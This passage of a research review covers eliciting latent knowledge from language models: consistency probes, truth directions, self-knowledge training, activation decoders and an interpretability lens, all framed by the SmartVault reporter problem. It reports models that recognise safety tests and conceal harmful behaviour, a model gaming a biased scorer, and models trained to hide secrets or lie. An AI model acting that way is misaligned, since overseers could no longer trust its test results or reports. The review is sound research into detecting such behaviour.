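In the third version, Alice sorted passages by topic in a few worked examples and always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nobody stated her opinion about the question itself. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the answer Alice would have given. The other label-free methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

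These experiments separate truth from a person's opinion more directly than the quirky models do, and the search often found the opinion instead of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues note, though, that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" appears twice. The weak-to-strong experiment that put the teacher's answer in the question has a similar weakness. In both cases, the researchers made the opinion far easier to find than it would usually be.

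Farquhar and colleagues still expect the underlying problem to persist. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. A stricter consistency test might exclude arbitrary features, such as the words "banana" and "shed", but not the beliefs of a coherent person. In a separate discussion, they gave a 70% chance that label-free methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful.

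When Mallen and colleagues ran CCS on the quirky models using only Alice's easy questions, it rarely went on to follow Bob, and it recovered 54% of the gap. When they used all the questions, including Bob's, it recovered 15%. They concluded that CCS gains nothing from doing without labels, and that its advantage is an inductive bias towards features that don't change with the speaker. A few trusted questions may therefore be more useful for CCS than many unlabeled ones.

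### Larger models and new kinds of question

If models have a general representation of truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on other kinds. Recent studies have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes generalised better in more capable models. They failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. The kind of probe also mattered very little in the more capable models. This supports the view that honest reporting gets easier as models improve.

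*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Probes trained on different tasks had little in common and didn't transfer, and the paper describes the representations of truth as irreconcilable and highly dependent on the task. Both findings could be correct, because generalising to negated statements is a smaller step than generalising to a different task. The second finding is more worrying for a reporter, because designers will rely on the reporter's answers to questions quite unlike the ones they could label.

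*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that good results on the training task can be misleading. Its probes were nearly perfect on simple factual statements from the fourth layer on. But between the fourth and tenth layers, their scores on negated statements were close to 0, so they labelled nearly all of them incorrectly. A plausible explanation is that they had learned to detect whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, regardless of the "not". Probes in the middle layers didn't have this problem, but testing only on simple statements would have given a designer no reason to prefer those layers.

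People know the answers to nearly all the questions in these studies, so a probe that learned to detect what is widely believed would score about as well as one that detected the truth. The studies do test whether a model has a stable representation of truth, which a direct translator needs, but they can't show that a trained reporter would use it.

In its experiments with conspicuous distractions, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) trained an easy-to-hard probe on questions about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on tasks such as judging solutions to mathematics problems. Most methods used to judge political claims sorted them by political leaning instead, although the prompt clearly stated what to look for. On a mix of political opinion and mathematics questions, one method that repeatedly retrained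 on its own answers ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

They had hoped that training one probe on both easy labels and consistency would combine their advantages. It sometimes did better than other methods, but none of the methods they tried was reliable. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They also didn't test ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, so their results are only indirect evidence about the naive strategy.

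### Why planted mistakes may be easier to see through

Most of the encouraging results come from models that researchers trained to make certain mistakes or keep certain secrets. A quirky model first learns a great deal about the world from ordinary text, and then brief fine-tuning teaches it when to give a different answer. The original knowledge can remain almost intact, which would explain why probes in the middle layers find it and why lighter fine-tuning made it easier to find.

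Some planted mistakes even require the model to work out the truth. For example, it has to know a sum to raise the first digit by one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bob's rule about hemispheres doesn't require the model to know which hemisphere a city is in, and the best method still recovered 92% of the gap on that dataset.

Another difference is that the model was fine-tuned on both Alice's answers and Bob's. It had to answer the same kind of question differently depending on the name, which put strong pressure on it to keep the truth separate from Bob's version. A real labeler's mistakes aren't labeled with a name. If the labeler is right about nearly everything in the training data, training puts little pressure on a network to build separate representations of the truth and the labeler's opinion in the places where a reporter would look. People's natural mistakes are also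 mixed in with everything else in the text a model learns from.

Natural human mistakes aren't always hard for a model to avoid. In the blog-post task, the models that Wen and colleagues trained without labels avoided many of the mistakes that human annotators made on their own, although text on the internet may have helped.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The team recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activations. They describe this as a proof of concept and recommend trying the methods on more complex models. Knowing that a secret existed and that it was a single word helped them, whereas the SmartVault's owner has no such description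 of the tampering.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of models that say things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception worked best, along with prompts that encourage honesty. These methods may not help against a human simulator, which needn't be lying in the ordinary sense. If training has taught it that a good answer is whatever a person would conclude, an instruction to be honest may not change its answer. Other methods have the model put its hidden knowledge into words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) does this by training a second persona inside the model.

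*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes a method that directly addresses the choice between the two reporters. The method trains a model under oversight of varying quality and tells it the quality in each case. When people use the model, they ask for the answers that an ideal evaluator would want. The hope is that the model will learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend that pattern beyond the best evaluator in its training. But the model might instead learn to imitate that evaluator, and a test could distinguish the two outcomes only if it included facts that the evaluator gets wrong.

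Christiano's suggestion about Go could be turned into such a test. Amateur players would label positions that they judge correctly, and a much stronger program would learn to answer questions from those labels. Researchers would also have to train the program to predict what amateurs say about a position, so that it could answer by imitating them. They would then ask about positions that the program plays well but amateurs typically misjudge, so they would not need to plant mistakes.

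## Whether language models have beliefs to report, and whether trained self-reports track them

In the Go test, researchers would compare the program's answers with its own judgement of each position. This assumes that the program has a single judgement and that its moves reveal it. The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator similarly assumes that a model's beliefs are distinct from everything else it represents. If they aren't, a reporter could avoid simulating people and still have no definite beliefs to translate.

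### Representing something without believing it

The vault's predictor might forecast a robbery by tracking what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what a detective would conclude a week later. It might also represent what another very capable AI would infer from the same sensors. That AI's conclusions would match the predictor's in nearly every training example. A reporter that learned to read the AI's conclusions instead of the predictor's would answer accurately until the two differed, without simulating a human.

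The predictor may also have no single belief to report. It may consist of several parts that produce their own estimates, with its forecast depending on all of them. A reporter might then read only the part that usually agrees with the overall forecast, which would work until that part stopped agreeing. If the reporter instead combined all the parts, several slightly wrong ways of combining them could fit the training data.

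A reporter that found the right representation would still have to interpret it, because a model can rely on assumptions it doesn't explicitly store. Similarly, people watching a film can tell that a night has passed between two scenes without anyone mentioning it. The reporter has to infer such assumptions from the representation without adding conclusions of its own. If it did add its own, the report could sound sensible even if much of it were guesswork, and an evaluator who didn't know what the model had stored would struggle to notice.

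These worries are speculative, but ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. The worries would remain even if training never produced a human simulator.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein try to define what would make a representation in a language model a belief. They look for a way the model internally marks a claim as true or false and uses that mark to produce its output.

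They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what somebody believes don't work. One can pay a person for accurate forecasts, for example. If the person states a probability *x*, the Brier rule pays $1 − (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and $1 − *x*² if it doesn't. Somebody whose real probability is *p* then expects to receive:

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²)

This is highest when *x* = *p*, so an honest report earns the most money. But a language model can't receive money, and money may not motivate it. The loss used to train a reporter can act as a similar scoring rule, but it scores answers against the labels, so the best-scoring answer is the probability that a labeler will say yes.

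Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Standard | What it requires | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions where the model should know the answer | Other properties fit the same questions, such as "true and easy to check online" |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a claim doesn't change it | What most Westerners believe may be coherent too |
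| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | There is weak evidence that current models fail this |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one would on a belief, to decide what to output | Nobody understands the model's overall procedure well enough to test this fully |

Truth probes mostly test the first three. To test use, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers could change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, then see whether it recommends a newspaper instead. If it does, the model was probably using that representation as a belief.

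A language model's representation of what people believe might come close to meeting all four standards. It would be accurate on settled questions, fairly coherent, and available for every subject, and the model would use it constantly because people's beliefs affect what they write. It would fail only the requirement that the model use it *as a belief*, which is the hardest part to test.

The vault's predictor is an easier case. Changing its representation of the diamond's location should alter its forecast of what the camera would show, while changing its representation of the owner's opinion should alter only its forecast of what the owner does.

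Herrmann and Levinstein think it is possible that no representation in a language model meets their standards. If none does, they think it would be much less useful to describe the model as having beliefs.

### The assistant as a character

A more radical view is that the assistant users talk to is a character. Language models train on text by many people and learn to continue a document in whatever voice it has. On this view, fine-tuning only makes the assistant the default character. When somebody asks what the assistant believes, the model produces what that character would say. An honest assistant and a lying one would both be performances, and neither would reveal what the network itself believes, if it believes anything.

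But a character's ignorance doesn't show that its author is ignorant, since a novelist who knows medicine can write a doctor who is confidently wrong about it. The quirky models were a bit like this, in that their answers changed with the name in the prompt but probes could still recover the truth. So a model that is playing a character may still have information to report. The character-playing view mainly gives a reason to doubt that asking the character is a good way to get it.

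It also gives another reason to expect imitation. Fine-tuning on easy questions might select either a well-informed person as the character or a narrator who reports whatever the network has worked out, since both would give answers that match the labels. The training text has many examples of well-informed people, but none of an author who could report facts that nobody knew.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic announced in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*, gives some evidence about how a trained model treats the characters it plays. The researchers used a new technique to list the words a model is inclined to produce at each point in its computation. In a model trained as an assistant, words for the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.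 When the assistant played another character, the technique found words marking its answers as fictional.

This counts against the idea that the assistant is just one voice among many. The trained model seems to keep the assistant's point of view even when speaking as another character. But training gave it that point of view, which could still be that of a character who believes what a sensible person would.

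### Knowledge without a theory of belief

We may not need to settle whether a model has beliefs to say that it knows something. ARC's criteria are that the model tracks a fact, such as the diamond on the pedestal being fake, and that this improves its predictions. Researchers could also disrupt the model's record of the fact and see whether its predictions get worse. If they do, a reporter that denies the fact is failing to report information the model uses, whether or not we call that information a belief.

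Herrmann and Levinstein also treat success as a reason to attribute beliefs, since true beliefs would help explain it. They reject the argument that a language model can't know anything because all it does is predict text. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so is useful. In the same way, a system trained to predict text might track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

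The reply that success is evidence of knowledge works better for the vault than for a language model. A model that predicts text does well by repeating a popular myth wherever people usually repeat it, so its success may show only that it knows what people write. A predictor can also succeed by using a shortcut. If footage always freezes after a certain noise, the predictor could learn to forecast frozen footage without representing what the thief does to the camera. Success is therefore good evidence that a model knows a particular fact when we can show that the fact contributed to the success, but it doesn't establish that the model has one general set of beliefs for a reporter to consult.

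### Predicting whether it knows the answer

Models can also report facts about themselves, and these are easier to check. Researchers can ask a model what it will do, then run it and compare its behaviour with its answer. The training labels come from that behaviour, so they can be correct even when no person could have guessed them. The main risk is that the model learns to make plausible guesses about its behaviour from the text of the question, as an outsider could.

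Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and checked the answers against a key. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model for the probability of "I know" and fine-tuned the whole model on the labels.

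They tested how well this output separated questions the model could usually answer from those it usually couldn't, again using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The results for their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
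| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped with other subjects, but much less than training on those subjects directly. The probabilities were often very inaccurate on new kinds of question. On the stories, the model trained only on trivia gave uniformly low estimates.

The estimates also responded sensibly to new information. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing. When the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the estimate rose to 78%. Hints for mathematics problems raised the estimate even when they were incorrect, but correct hints raised it more.

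An outsider could do much of this too, since anyone can see that an obscure question is hard and that an article containing the answer makes it easier. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general instead of what it knows. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. Swapping the two models' training labels had a small effect. The models probably have some self-knowledge, but general difficulty could account for a lot of the score.

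The labels also define knowing as agreeing with an answer key. If the key contains a common misconception, a model that repeats the misconception gets the label "I know".

### Predicting what it would say

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues say that a model introspects on a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. In practice, they tested this by giving the second model many examples of the first one's behaviour.

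The questions were about what a model would do in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it were asked to complete a sentence, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers got the labels by actually giving the model the sentence or the options and recording its response. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples and tested it on new datasets, without letting it reason in writing before answering.

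| Whose behaviour | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More training examples didn't remove the gap. In a further test, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 1,000 answers from a different model. This training changed its behaviour but included no new questions about itself. Where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

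A plausible guess from the visible text therefore scores clearly worse on these questions, unlike in many of the other studies. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the comparison doesn't control for how similar the two models are. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly because it works differently, and a near-copy of Llama might do about as well as Llama itself. With that control, the later study found no introspection about knowledge of language.

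The advantage also disappeared on harder questions. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a character in their own story. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time. Training on self-prediction also didn't consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

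Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may begin computing its answer to the hypothetical question and then extract the property it needs. This would explain both the successes and the failures, because the method would work when the answer is a single word but not when it is a whole story.

If that is right, the model is reporting what it would *say*, and a human simulator could do this perfectly. If it would tell the owner that the diamond is safe, it would correctly predict that answer without using the predictor's evidence of the theft. A model can therefore predict its own answers accurately and still fail to report what it knows, which is the failure ELK is about.

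### Asking questions about activations

Other researchers train a second model to read the first one's internal state, a setup much closer to ARC's reporter. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 and called it LatentQA. They ran a language model on a conversation, inserted its activations into another copy of the model, and fine-tuned that copy, the decoder, to answer questions about the activations.

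The labels came from instructions at the start of artificially generated conversations. For example, if the instructions told the assistant to talk like a pirate, the decoder might have to describe the assistant's tone. The decoder sometimes got activations from the instructions and sometimes only from the rest of the conversation. A person reading the conversation could often answer the same questions.

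Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether such decoders report anything that isn't already in the input. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

Researchers compared a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text and the question. They started with questions that earlier work had used to test decoders, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama, both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the decoder 61%. These questions therefore can't show that a decoder is reading anything beyond the input.

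Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and asked a language model the questions using only that reconstruction. On most of the six topics, this did about as well as the decoder. A decoder could also be recovering the text internally and then answering from its own general knowledge. That would make it a human simulator of sorts, with the recovered text taking the place of the vault's footage.

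To separate the two possibilities, they invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. The decoder never saw the biographies. It received activations from prompts that mentioned a person's name but none of the facts in question. These were the results for Llama on each person's country of origin:

| The invented facts | Ordinary model, text only | LatentQA decoder |
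|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotypes that go with the name | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled among the people | 2% | 3% |
| Entirely made up, including the countries | 0% | 0% |

The decoder's score fell from 72% to almost zero once names stopped giving the answers away. Li and colleagues think it beat the ordinary model in the first row partly because it had learned to answer briefly and the test counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer. When the decoder read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones.

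They also did the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the decoder and having it read activations from a target model that had never encountered them. The LatentQA decoder still gave the made-up answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. The target model couldn't have supplied an invented food or country, so the decoder was reporting its own knowledge as the target's.

This is worrying for the naive strategy because a reporter could appear to translate the predictor's state while mostly answering from what it had learned elsewhere. The researchers could notice this in the experiments because they had invented the facts, but the SmartVault's owner couldn't.

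### Broader training, and secrets missing from the text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on much more varied questions. They kept the questions about instructions and added seven existing classification tasks, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" In a third kind of task, the decoder had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The answers came from the text itself, so they could make as many examples as they liked. The full training set had about a million examples.

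They add each activation **v** to the decoder's own activation **h** at a placeholder in the prompt:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

Giving **v** the same length as **h** keeps the inserted signal on the decoder's usual scale, so the same decoder can read activations from different layers or the difference between two models' activations.

They tested the decoder on models that others had trained to keep secrets, including the ones that hint at a word without saying it. The decoder had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. It found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. On three kinds of secret, it beat all the earlier methods that examined internals, and on two of them it at least matched the best method that only questions the model.

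The secret word appeared nowhere in the text the decoder could have reconstructed, so recovering that text wouldn't be enough to identify it. In another test, the target model's prompt contained hidden instructions in encoded form, and the decoder identified them 59% of the time. This result is less clear, because a reader who could recover the prompt and decode it would also have done well.

Karvonen and colleagues also built their own version of the test with shuffled facts about invented people. Accuracy on the openly available models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. This is evidence of some privileged information. But the target models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the decoders missed most of the information the models could give directly. Karvonen and colleagues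 note that this knowledge was fragile, since the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

The decoders often guessed wrong, and they rarely expressed uncertainty, because nobody had trained them to. An owner who asked about the diamond would get a fluent answer whether or not it was correct.

The training scheme is an actual example of fine-tuning on questions with known answers. But people could check all of the question-and-answer labels, and the task of predicting nearby tokens directly rewards a decoder for recovering the surrounding text, which is the first step in imitating what a reader would conclude from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with both this task and the LatentQA data, and cites text recovery as a reason these systems are hard to evaluate. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and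 text written by the target model. It predicts that the biggest improvements will come from a better training task that needs no labels, but nobody has found one yet.

Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which would use questions that the target and the decoder answer differently when given the same text. If the decoder switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

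### The words a model is ready to say

The technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens, avoids training a decoder and needs no labelled answers. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, now or later, and average this over many contexts. If **h** is an activation, *ℓ* a layer, and *t* and *t*′ positions in the text, they compute:

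*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final layer, *t*′) / ∂**h**(layer *ℓ*, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

They average over positions in a thousand pieces of text. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging matters because a word might score highly in any single context for reasons specific to that context.

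When the researchers told a model to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" inside the model. The lens also picked up a bug in code the model was reading. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake", which suggested the model recognised the test. In a model trained to score well under a biased scoring system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

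A careful reader of the same text could have guessed some of these. "Halfway" reasonably describes counting to three, and an artificial test may look artificial to anybody. Interventions provide better evidence because guessing can't explain their effects. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens finds, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. When they removed the ones that marked a test as fake, some models showed harmful behaviour that they had otherwise concealed. These representations therefore do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, although the model may use a representation without treating it as true.

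The lens would give the SmartVault's owner only limited help. It produces single words, so "diamond" and "stolen" might mean that the diamond is gone, that the thief hopes to steal it, or that the owner fears he will. It also finds only what the model is disposed to put into words, which excludes most of the model's representations. A predictor could track tampering in terms that correspond to no word, and ontology mismatch is most worrying in those cases.

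In a final experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, though they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new internal representations mostly undid the improvement. So training a model's reports can change how it reasons. If this also applies to reports about facts, a model fine-tuned to give the answers people would give might begin to rely on those conclusions in its own reasoning.
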